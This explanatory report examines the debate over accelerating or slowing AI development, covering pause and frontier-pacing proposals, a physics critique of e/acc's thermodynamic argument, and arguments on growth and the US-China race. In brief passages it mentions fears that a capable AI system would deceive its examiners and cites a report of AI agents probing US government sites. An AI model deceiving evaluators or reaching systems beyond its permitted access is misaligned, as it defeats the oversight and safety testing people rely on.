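# Accelerating or Slowing AI: The Arguments, and What a Testable Slowdown Would Be

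## The two stances and the words they use

The debate over the pace of artificial intelligence is about how quickly companies and governments should develop more capable AI systems. In its simplest form, it is a disagreement between two people who both believe that AI may transform medicine, work, science and war within their lifetimes. One wants the change as soon as possible, because each year of delay is a year without its benefits. The other wants it to come more slowly, because making AI safe takes time and may not be finished before the change arrives.

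Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological progress (in this report, progress in AI), or at least not hold it back. Deceleration is the family of views that AI progress should be slower than it would be by default. Few people call themselves decelerationists; "decel" is mostly accelerationists' word for their opponents.

The two people may want much the same future. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises a 2023 debate on pausing AI, hosted by Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism. David Manheim, a participant, concluded that most of the disagreement was "predictive, rather than about values". Those who expected alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) to go well opposed a pause, and those who expected trouble were mostly open to evidence that particular systems were safe. But everyone in that debate already thought AI was dangerous.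 Some accelerationists outside it would be content for machines to succeed humanity, and no forecast about alignment will resolve that difference in values.

Other people reject the terms of the argument. Citation Needed's polemic *Effective obfuscation* attacks both camps, arguing that their shared belief in imminent, all-powerful AI draws attention away from the harm existing systems do to workers, artists and the targets of biased algorithms.

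### From full speed to a ban

Most people who want to speed up everything identify with effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began online in 2022 and argues from thermodynamics, evolution and markets. Its founders' *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* describes civilisation as an adaptive process that people should help along. Bayeslord, a pseudonymous co-founder, still called safety work valuable "reliability engineering", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, and objected only to being guided by fear.

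People who call for speed usually also claim that nobody should set the pace from above, because competing firms discover good uses for a technology better than any regulator can. The founders of e/acc hold both views, but a person can hold either one alone. For example, someone who wants speed would welcome a government pouring public money into giant data centres, which would dismay someone who trusts markets. Caution can also lead someone to oppose controls on the pace. Nora Belrose opposed a pause in the 2023 debate because she expected it to drive research into illegal laboratories and less careful countries.

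Some people would speed up only certain technologies. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, named this position d/acc in late 2023, with the "d" standing chiefly for defence. Its supporters want to build vaccines, secure software and other protective tools quickly, and are warier of technologies that help attackers.

Pacing the frontier means deliberately controlling when AI systems above a given capability level are developed. The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any model has reached. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, set out a plan for pacing it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, holds a similar view. He wrote, in remarks that appear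 in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), that progress will still be rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be".

A pause is a halt to a stated activity, either for a stated time or until some condition is met, and supporters disagree about which. The simplest version stops the largest training runs for six months. Hardly anyone in the 2023 debate would defend it, although many participants had signed a letter requesting it. Some preferred a "surgical" pause just before AI becomes dangerous, when safety researchers could learn the most from the available models. Its length would depend on how far ahead the careful developers were. With a two-year lead over China, they could stop for a little under two years. Manheim wanted to pause until governments had set up a regulator able to examine new models. A person could sensibly support one of these policies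 and oppose the other two.

The most extreme proposals are a total stop and a legal ban. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Those who favour a stop generally fear that a sufficiently capable system would deceive its examiners, which would make testing useless as a safeguard. Astral Codex Ten estimated that a stop might hold for a few decades at most, because cheaper chips and better methods would eventually make frontier training possible on ordinary computers.

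The labels "accelerationist" and "decelerationist" fit individuals badly. The blog's author put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20% and the chance of ruin or steep decline within a century without AI at more than 50%, and still thought that short, well-designed pauses could help a great deal. Those are one person's guesses, but they are consistent with each other, and neither label describes them. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) argues for pacing from the accelerationist side, under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

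### A short chronology

The word "accelerationism" came from philosophy. In the 1990s the English philosopher Nick Land, then at the University of Warwick, began to popularise the idea that capitalism and technology drive each other forward faster than people can respond. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land wrote that accelerationism carries the prediction that "you'll be too slow to deal with it coherently".

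In May 2022 a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism in a post he later admitted was partly a joke. *Forbes* has since identified him as Guillaume Verdon. He and his co-founders took from Land the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than a thousand people signed at first, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

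Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, responded to the mood of that year with his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October. He borrowed Land's phrase "techno-capital machine". According to Citation Needed, he also likened people who would restrain AI to murderers, on the grounds that AI might save lives.

The frontier companies kept building for three years after the letter. In July 2026, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. On 12 September Amodei published his essay, and within nine hours Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it or its general direction. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, and David Sacks, a former Trump official, objected that it would let China catch up.

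### What goes into a frontier model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. In later stages, mainly reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the computer strengthens whatever led to good results. Four inputs determine how capable the model becomes.

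- **Computation.** Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). More chips, faster chips and longer runs all raise it.
- **Algorithms.** Better training methods let the same computation yield a more capable model.
- **Data.** Pretraining needs text, code and images. Reinforcement learning needs tasks whose results someone, or some program, can score.
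- **Researchers.** People devise the algorithms, choose the data and work out why a run has failed. They need computation as well, since the way to test an idea is to train something with it.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. Suppose, with invented figures, that the training compute of the largest models grows fourfold each year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. If governments froze training compute at today's level and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still grow threefold a year. A 144-fold gain would take about four and a half years instead of two, so the freeze would slow progress considerably without stopping it. How much algorithms would keep improving is open to dispute, because a shortage of large experiments should hold them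 back somewhat. Astral Codex Ten guessed that the effect of a short pause would be very slight.

One training stage can also substitute for another. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that they scored 127 and 149 for general capability, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Anyone tracking only pretraining loss would have seen almost no progress between them. According to Lorica, Anthropic has concluded that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

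Researchers used to be the input that money could expand only slowly, but that is changing because AI now does part of their work. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Researchers use code to build training systems, run experiments and analyse the results, so a better model helps its makers produce the next one sooner, and that one helps more. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. A company with enough chips can also run more copies of the AI that does this work, so its research capacity depends partly on its supply of chips.

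The strength of the loop is less certain. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, and that the loop was the main cause. He can see Anthropic's internal figures and most people cannot, which gives his view weight but makes it hard to check. The employees who signed the July statement were more guarded. They thought that automated research was close and that its effect on the speed of progress was hard to predict.

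### Level and rate

The *level* of capability is what the best models can do on a given date. The *rate* is how much that level rises in a month or a year. A policy can change one while barely changing the other.

A rule that nobody may train a model more powerful than GPT-4 caps the level of AI capability. A "speed limit" on self-improving AI, which Amodei proposes as one possible agreement between rival powers, slows the rise in capability without stopping it. He would slow progress from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and he compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. The comparison is loose, because a missile cap stops the danger from growing once both sides reach it, whereas both sides' AI would keep getting more powerful under a speed limit.

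A six-month pause can cut the rate of AI progress to zero and still leave the level of capability a year later almost where it would have been without the pause. Chips keep improving while training is halted, and every company can use the better chips as soon as the pause ends. The resulting jump in capability is called an overhang. Whether overhangs would be large is disputed, but because they are possible, a drop in the rate does not prove a lasting delay in the level.

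The recursive loop complicates matters further, because it makes the rate of progress depend on how capable models already are. If more capable models speed up research, progress can accelerate even during a slowdown. Suppose the best models gained 10 points on a hypothetical index last year and would gain 30 this year with AI's help, but a pacing agreement holds them to 20. By Altman's standard this is a slowdown, since progress is slower than it could have been, but it is also twice as fast as the year before. People who heard company heads promise to slow down and then saw the fastest year on record could understandably think the company heads had lied.

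### A word without a number

People who agree that AI development should "slow down" can still disagree on every policy, because the phrase doesn't specify a quantity, a baseline or an end date.

The most obvious gap is the lack of an agreed quantity to slow. In the 2023 debate, the usual candidate was training compute, with GPT-4's compute as the threshold. Amodei speaks of the rate at which capabilities improve. In November 2026, two months after the company heads had agreed to slow down, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was still proposing what to measure. He put forward perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text and rises and falls with pretraining loss (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*). A measure of this kind would have missed most of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3.

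The index example already has two baselines, last year's pace and the pace that would have occurred without the agreement. The second is a counterfactual that nobody can observe, so anyone who claims that a slowdown worked has to estimate it. A third, geopolitical baseline is the distance to a rival. Amodei would let democracies slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and that limit changes with China's progress.

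End dates vary just as much. Some proposals would end the slowdown after six months, some when a regulator starts operating, and some never. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies spend the time on alignment, which is a separate condition from speed.

Vagueness of this kind lets people sign the same statement, but it also wastes their arguments, because they can end up arguing about different things. Manheim reported that many opponents of a pause in 2023 "were opposed to something different" from what its supporters had in mind. In September 2026 Berkowitz wondered whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant. The same report includes a challenge from Sacks, who told OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves voluntarily or be exposed as seeking favourable regulation. Neither Sacks nor Altman has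 named a number that would show him to be wrong, so if OpenAI released its next model three months later than planned, Altman could call that pacing and Sacks could call it an ordinary delay.

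## The e/acc argument from thermodynamics

Most people who want faster AI point to what it could do for medicine or economic growth, but the founders of effective accelerationism start from physics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Guillaume Verdon and Bayeslord published in July 2022, is a set of loose points that can be arranged into an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

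1. When a source of energy drives matter, the matter rearranges itself so that it captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. The founders call this dissipative adaptation, a term they take from the physicist Jeremy England.
2. Life, evolution, intelligence and capitalism are all examples of dissipative adaptation, at different scales.
3. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter does this better, which means larger and smarter civilisations.
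4. So people should help the process along and should not try to slow it.

AI matters to the founders because most free energy lies outside the solar system, and they think intelligence will need non-biological hardware to reach it. Verdon also put the idea in religious language in a post as Beff Jezos: "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us" (quoted in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon*, 2024).

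### Entropy, free energy and Crooks's relation

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system's particles would look the same from the outside. Ink spread through a glass of water has vastly more possible arrangements than ink sitting in one corner, so random motion nearly always spreads the ink rather than gathering it. More generally, the total entropy of an isolated system almost never falls, which is the second law of thermodynamics. Physicists write entropy as S = k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements and k is Boltzmann's constant, a very small number.

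Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. Petrol and oxygen hold a lot of it, but after the petrol burns, the energy is warmth in the air, and hardly any of it can move a car. Physicists call this loss of free energy dissipation. Heat Q that flows into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T.

Living things stay organised by dissipating energy. They take in food, which is rich in free energy, and give off heat, so total entropy rises even while the organism keeps its shape. Nobody disputes this, but it shows only that the second law permits life. The e/acc argument depends on the stronger claim that the second law favours life, for which e/acc's founders rely on a result that Gavin Crooks derived in 1999.

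Imagine filming every particle during some process and playing the film backwards. The laws of motion permit the backward sequence too, but it is usually much less likely. Crooks found how much less:

probability of forward path ÷ probability of reverse path = exp(total entropy produced ÷ k)

*Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) explains that the reverse of a microscopic process is always possible, but the odds against it grow exponentially with the entropy produced. A process that produces 1k of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, is about 2.7 times as likely as its reverse, and one that produces 10k is about 22,000 times as likely. The founders take the word "exponentially" from this relationship.

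E/acc proponents, though, use the result to compare different possible futures. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon claims that configurations "better at acquiring free energy and dissipating more heat are exponentially more likely". The result implies that these configurations are more likely than their own reversals, but not that they are more likely than other futures.

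A little algebra shows the gap. Suppose a system in state A can go to B or to C, by a single path in each case. Writing Crooks's relation once for each path and dividing gives

P(A→B) ÷ P(A→C) = exp[(S_B − S_C) ÷ k] × P(B→A) ÷ P(C→A)

where S_B and S_C are the entropies produced on the way to B and to C. Let these be 20k and 10k. If the system returns from B as readily as from C, then B is 22,000 times as likely as C, and Verdon is right. But if the return from B is a million times rarer than the return from C, C is about 45 times as likely as B, even though it produces half the entropy. The return probabilities depend on the barriers between the states, and the amount of entropy produced does not fix those barriers. A library would produce far more entropy by burning than by standing there, yet books last for centuries, because paper needs a good deal of heat before it catches fire.

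### England's bound on self-replication

The founders also rely on the work of Jeremy England, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Statistical physics of self-replication*, England (2013) asked what minimum amount of heat a system must release when it copies itself, given that growth is irreversible in practice. For example, one bacterium readily becomes two, but nobody has observed the second one turning back into the food it was made from.

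He considered a population of replicators in surroundings at temperature T. In a short time dt, each replicator has a probability g·dt of making a copy, and the new copy has a probability δ·dt of reverting to the raw materials it came from. Growth is therefore g/δ times as likely as its reversal. Averaging Crooks's relation over all the microscopic paths then gives a minimum for the entropy that each copy produces:

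q/kT + Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here q is the heat released per copy and Δs is the change in the system's internal entropy, in units of k.

One of England's examples is an RNA molecule that copies itself in about an hour and takes about four years to fall apart in water. The lower bound on the heat it must release is 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction releases about 10, so the molecule operates close to the limit. DNA takes around 30 million years to fall apart by the same measure. A DNA molecule copying itself by that reaction at the same speed would have to release at least 16 kilocalories per mole, which is more than the reaction can release. Fragile replicators therefore have an advantage, because they need to release less heat to grow quickly.

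The e/acc reading has some basis in England's paper. If two replicators are equally durable and organised, he writes, the one that gives off more heat "has the potential to grow accordingly faster". The word "potential" matters because the bound is only the least heat a replicator must give off to grow at a given rate. It doesn't imply that replicators tend to give off more heat than they must, or that doing so makes them grow faster.

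England also points out that the bound depends only on the ratio g/δ. Net growth can therefore rise without limit while the minimum entropy per copy stays the same. If g is 10 and δ is 1, net growth is 9 and each copy must produce at least 2.3 units of entropy. If g is 1,000 and δ is 100, net growth is 900 and the minimum is still 2.3 units.

His estimate for the gut bacterium *E. coli* makes the same point with a whole organism. It gives off less than six times the minimum heat for a cell that grows and lasts as it does. (The 2012 preprint of England's *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* had put the figure below three, so the estimate is rough.) England was impressed by how little the bacterium wastes. He added that thermodynamics might allow it to grow dramatically faster while giving off the same heat. The speed of its chemical reactions probably limits its growth much more than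 thermodynamics does.

### What physicists make of the wider reading

Even this modest result may not hold in its usual form. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts Crooks's relation and England's general method but argues that no replicator can behave as the bound assumes. If each member of a population had a fixed chance of copying itself and a fixed chance of reverting to raw materials, the minimum entropy per copy would be ln(g/δ) + ln n, where n is the population size. That minimum grows without limit as the population grows, but a real replicator produces a finite amount of entropy per copy, so the two rates cannot both be fixed.

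Real organisms escape the contradiction because they decay into something other than their food. A dead bacterium becomes debris through a process with no fixed relation to the one that built it. Kolchinsky put the observed death rate of *E. coli*, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, into England's formula and got a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy per division. That is less than a cell produces by using one molecule of ATP, its standard fuel. The bacterium actually produces about 330 billion units. A minimum tens of billions of times below the real value can hardly explain why bacteria, let alone companies, grow as they do.

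The founders could answer that they were relying on dissipative adaptation, England's later and broader hypothesis. It concerns particles that are continually driven by an outside force, such as shaking or light. Some arrangements of the particles absorb more energy from that force than others. An arrangement that absorbs a burst of energy can cross an energy barrier into a new shape, and if it then loses that energy as heat, it cannot easily go back. These one-way changes accumulate, and the particles may end up looking well adapted to the force. Dilip Kondepudi and colleagues saw something similar with 40 metal beads in oil under a high voltage. From random starting positions, the beads tended to settle into branching patterns that lowered the electrical resistance and dissipated energy faster.

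England offered this as a hypothesis to be tested system by system. He also accepted that dissipation need not keep rising, since a strong push sometimes breaks a system into pieces that absorb very little energy. The tendency can even reverse close to equilibrium, where Ilya Prigogine had shown decades earlier that simple systems settle into the state that produces the least entropy.

Other writers are divided. *Hierarchical Autocatalytic Systems as a Bridge between Maximum Entropy Production and Bayesian* (2026), a numerical study of chemical replicators, treats dissipative adaptation as a rule for any driven system of many parts, so Verdon is not alone in the strong reading. But it also acknowledges that Kolchinsky's result contradicts some strong readings of England's bound. *The world beyond physics* (2022) calls England's picture very elegant but leaves open whether real living things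 fit it. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) agrees that people should align themselves with the will of the universe, but says that explaining life and consciousness will probably take new physics.

The claim that nature maximises entropy is also ambiguous unless it specifies which system's entropy. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) discusses a model in which a self-organising structure draws power from an electrical source. The structure dissipates the most power when the whole circuit dissipates only half of its possible maximum. In the model, evolution continues past that point until the whole circuit reaches its maximum. This supports a version of the maximum-entropy idea, though the paper adds that experimental tests remain underdeveloped. The model also distinguishes the energy passing through a civilisation from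 the entropy of everything, which e/acc conflates.

### The Sun and civilisation

The difference between those two quantities is enormous, as a rough calculation shows. Dividing the power that something gives off by its temperature gives its approximate entropy output. (For light the exact figure is a third higher, which makes no difference here.)

| Source | Power (watts) | Temperature (kelvin) | Entropy output (watts per kelvin) |
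|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5,800 | 7 × 10²² |
| Human civilisation | 2 × 10¹³ | 300 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Dust shell absorbing all the Sun's light | 4 × 10²⁶ | 300 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

The Sun produces about a trillion times as much entropy as all of humanity's machines, so building data centres would be a poor way to maximise entropy. Darkening the Earth's surface so that it absorbed one more percent of the sunlight reaching it would dissipate about eighty times as much energy as civilisation does. Surrounding the Sun with the shell of dark dust in the last row would do even more. The dust would absorb the sunlight and re-emit it as heat at 300 kelvin, multiplying the entropy output by about 19. An advanced civilisation could do the same with solar collectors, but the dust would work equally well with nobody alive. If the aim were the largest total entropy instead of the fastest rate of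 production, it would be best to drop everything into black holes, which hold far more entropy than stars of the same mass.

Verdon has a reply of sorts in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, where he notes that a person produces much more heat than a rock of similar mass. Per kilogram, a resting human also gives off about 7,000 times as much heat as the Sun. But a burning candle gives off about a thousand times as much as a human. Verdon himself describes life as "a sort of fire", and this measure would rank an ordinary fire above a person.

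### Energy and intelligence as the goal

No e/acc supporter wants to wrap the Sun in dust. The founders' text also supports a more sensible reading, in which the goal is to grow intelligence and entropy is a by-product. They write of turning free energy into "utility at grander and grander scales" and of increasing the amount of intelligence in the universe. On this reading, a civilisation that spreads among the stars has great value, unlike a dust cloud, which has none.

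Verdon prefers to measure progress by energy. He wants humanity to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. A Type I civilisation uses as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, nearly 9,000 times what people use today, and a Type II civilisation uses the Sun's whole output. He contrasts this goal with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can, often by reducing suffering. He argues that feelings are subjective and that people who aim at pleasure may end up scrolling through videos forever, whereas energy is objective and hard to game.

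Energy use is easier to measure than happiness, but it is also easy to game. A heater running in an empty house counts towards the total. A country that replaced its old light bulbs with efficient ones would score lower, even though its rooms were just as bright. AI raises the same problem, because better chips and algorithms get more intelligence out of each unit of energy. Anyone who cares about intelligence would call that progress, but measured by energy use it would be a step back unless people used the savings to run more machines.

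The intelligence reading is the best version of e/acc, but physics gives it little support. Neither Crooks's relation nor England's bound singles out intelligence. The founders argue that smarter systems find more free energy and so outcompete others. They extend this argument to consciousness, predicting that "zombie" intelligences with no inner life would be at a disadvantage against conscious ones, but they offer no evidence for this. The prediction matters because they have "no particular allegiance" to biological life. If it is wrong, the future they favour could contain enormous intelligence but no conscious beings.

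Verdon also says that e/acc is a thin framework which others can change as they like, and that talk of a thermodynamic god is partly a joke. That is a fair answer to critics who take every post literally. It doesn't defend his serious claim, in the same interview, that the laws of physics make the future statistically "better and grander", because physics has no measure of what is better.

### From what happens to what people should do

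The philosopher David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers on morals move from statements about what *is* to statements about what *ought* to be without explaining the step. The e/acc argument takes this step between its third premise and its conclusion. Even if the universe did favour bigger civilisations, someone could accept that fact and still regret it.

A reader illustrated the objection in a comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Suppose your mother has cancer, and the doctor could treat it but declines, saying it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor then gives an accurate lecture on the nitrogen cycle, but nothing in it is a reason to let her die.

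The founders can repair the logic by adding the premise that whatever the universe tends toward is good. But under the second law, the universe tends most reliably toward an end point where all the free energy is gone and no life is possible. Nobody in e/acc thinks this would be good, so they must be judging the universe's tendencies by some other standard. Verdon came close to stating one on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he said that the process that produced humanity "is good and we should keep it going" and called this the core thesis. He also speaks of a responsibility to continue that process. This is a moral commitment, and an opponent can reject it without making any mistake about physics. The same process also includes famine and smallpox, which people were right to resist.

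### Why an inevitable process would need help

Verdon compares thermodynamics to gravity, which applies to people whether or not they believe in it. But if growth is as certain as gravity, a movement like e/acc to promote it seems unnecessary, and if people can stop growth, the comparison fails.

He answers that the future is statistical. "We're not on stiff rails," he says, and people's beliefs can shift the odds. He borrows the word "hyperstition" for a belief that makes itself more likely to come true. He considers pessimism about technology one such belief, and e/acc is meant to spread optimism instead. This reply is reasonable, though limited. People can also have good reasons to hurry something that will happen anyway, as when they vaccinate against an epidemic that would eventually end on its own.

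But the reply removes most of the support that physics was supposed to give the argument. If human choices shift the odds, physics doesn't settle whether to speed up or slow down, and people have to compare the results of each. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), Verdon and Vitalik Buterin, who named d/acc, were still debating whether AI progress can or should be steered.

Thermodynamics is even less useful on the question of speed. The second law gives the direction of change but not its rate. At room temperature and ordinary pressure, for example, diamond is less stable than graphite, but it turns into graphite far too slowly for anyone to notice. Rates are the subject of kinetics, and the e/acc argument contains no kinetics. A civilisation could reach Type II a century late without violating any law of thermodynamics. If the delay also made it less likely to destroy itself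 on the way, it would probably capture more free energy in the long run, so someone who took the e/acc goal literally could favour a slowdown.

The second premise also makes the claimed tendency hard to refute by observation. The founders describe states, corporations and other groups as "meta-organisms", all products of the same adaptive process. A government that restricts AI is then as much a product of that process as a company that builds it, so a boom and a pause in AI would both fit the tendency.

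### Markets, intelligence and Fisher's theorem

The founders have another argument against controlling the pace of AI, which can hold even if the thermodynamic one fails. It rests on Land's idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Companies compete for resources, the useful ones receive more, and the economy keeps adapting to exploit new opportunities. In their view, officials work from simple models and partial information, reports lose accuracy as they move up a hierarchy, and corruption at the top harms everything below it.

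Much of this resembles the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that prices combine knowledge no planner could collect. When copper runs short, its price rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing why it is scarce. If intelligence means taking in information and adjusting behaviour to suit it, markets and evolution have some, and government departments sometimes do too.

A market can be intelligent in this sense without having good aims. Markets respond to what people will pay for, so people with more money have more influence. Verdon defends this in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview on the grounds that people who have invested well have shown that they deserve more to invest. Investing well does show that they can make a profit. But if an AI company risks the lives of people who never bought anything from it, prices don't reflect those people's objections. Economists call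 this kind of harm an externality, and it is the standard argument for regulation, even among people who admire markets.

The founders cite Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection to argue that competition must stay as free as possible. They state the theorem as a rule that a population's average fitness changes in proportion to its variance in fitness, and they conclude that regulation slows progress by suppressing variety.

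The theorem that the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930 is narrower. It equates the rate at which *natural selection* raises average fitness with the *additive genetic variance* in fitness, the part of the variation that comes from genes whose separate effects add up, so that parents pass it on reliably. Variation due to luck or upbringing doesn't count, and neither do the effects of particular combinations of genes, which reproduction breaks up. The theorem also leaves out everything besides selection that changes average fitness. A worsening climate, new parasites or overcrowding can lower a population's average fitness faster than selection raises it.

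A version for markets exists. Suppose two firms have equal shares of a market, one grows at 2% a year and the other at 10%, and neither rate changes. The average growth rate starts at 6% and rises as the faster firm gains share, at first by 0.16 percentage points a year, which is the variance of the two growth rates. If both firms grew at the same rate, the average would not rise, so the founders are right that variety matters.

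But "fitness" in this example means only growth, so the result is the same whether the faster-growing firm sells vaccines or cigarettes. The result also depends on firms keeping whatever made them grow, and a firm that grew through luck will not. And regulation can preserve the variance that the founders want, for example when a competition authority stops the largest AI company from buying its rivals.

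Selection also works by letting the less fit fail. This does little harm when a bad bakery closes, because its customers can go to another. It works for AI companies only if a failure mostly damages the company responsible.

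## Practical arguments for moving fast

A person can reject all of e/acc's arguments from physics and still want AI to advance quickly. The usual reasons are practical, and each depends on a claim that evidence could support or undermine.

### Lives and growth

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen lists three sources of economic growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations are shrinking in many rich countries and natural resources are limited, so he thinks only technology can keep growth going. He sees AI as a "universal problem solver" that would speed up technology in general. He expects it to prevent deaths from many common causes, including car crashes and pandemics, and concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives".

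Delay would also lower incomes long after it ended. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI would raise economic growth from 2% a year to 4%. If that increase came a year late, the economy would be about 2% smaller in every later year than without the delay.

Some people who want to slow AI down accept that it could soon bring large medical benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he also thinks building AI too fast is reckless.

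Fortune (2023) replied to Andreessen by asking whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in medicine, and what he made of the lives that AI might end. He has a fair answer to the first question, since a limit on general-purpose models would slow medical research too if scientists came to depend on them. The second question is harder for him, because he counts only the deaths that delay would cause, and a slower approach would also save lives if it made a deadly disaster less likely.

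A slowdown need not take away the models people already have. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies devote at least 70% of their computing power to serving outside customers. Drug researchers could then use current models more while they waited for better ones.

The argument assumes that the lack of more capable AI is slowing medical progress. Where that is true, a year's delay could do great harm. But a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which can take years even if the molecule was designed quickly. If trials are holding up a treatment, getting a better model a few months later will matter much less.

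### The race with China

The US government's main argument is that China will not stop, so the US would lose its lead if it slowed down. President Trump thinks that lead is decisive. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for pacing, according to *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026).

Trump's policy has mostly followed from this. Garekar (2026) recounts in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump revoked the Biden administration's directive on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025. Six months later, his "AI Action Plan" set out how to speed up innovation and reduce federal scrutiny. An executive order in June 2026 let companies decide whether to have the government review new models.

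Later in September, Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate safety efforts. He then told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes". "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he said (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but by 2 October Trump was rejecting calls for cooperation with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

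Other governments have given him some support for the premise. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Chinese state media described Amodei's proposal as an American strategy to contain China, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. These statements are weak evidence of what China would do if the US offered it a deal, because a government has little reason to volunteer a concession in advance.

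The AI Futures Project thinks China's AI progress depends heavily on America's. Much of it comes from algorithms that Americans discovered and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The group puts the US lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. These estimates imply that China on its own would advance at between a third and two-thirds of its present speed. They are the group's judgements rather than measurements, but they point to a real weakness in the race argument, which tends to assume that China's speed doesn't depend on America's.

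The risk of theft weakens the argument further. US companies are far from able to keep out a determined state's hackers, so a company that raced to build a superhuman model might be building it for China as well. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing capabilities progress while improving security as fast as possible could leave the US with a larger lead at the capability level where a lead matters most.

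In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the same group, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the US lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

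It is also unclear what winning would mean. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US cannot just stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model may not bring military dominance, because factories, energy and engineers matter too. If AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, he sees little reason to assume the US would still control it.

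The race argument holds only if China would keep up most of its speed without American models to learn from, and if a lead of several months is worth the risk of hurrying. The AI Futures Project's estimates count against the first condition. The second is largely a guess about how power will work under conditions nobody has seen.

### Learning by building

Aircraft became safe largely because people flew them, investigated the crashes and changed the designs. Accelerationists expect AI to become safe in a similar way. Developers can't anticipate every fault in a system before it exists, so they have to build it, let people use it and fix what goes wrong. OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. On this view, slowing development also slows the discovery of faults.

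Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to a significant degree. He compares studying alignment in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, opponents of a pause had the better argument in 2023. But he draws a different lesson for 2026, because he thinks the models are now worth studying and researchers need time to study them.

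Amodei also sees influence over other companies as a reason for careful companies to stay at the frontier. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, and he admits that staying at the frontier also accelerates the field.

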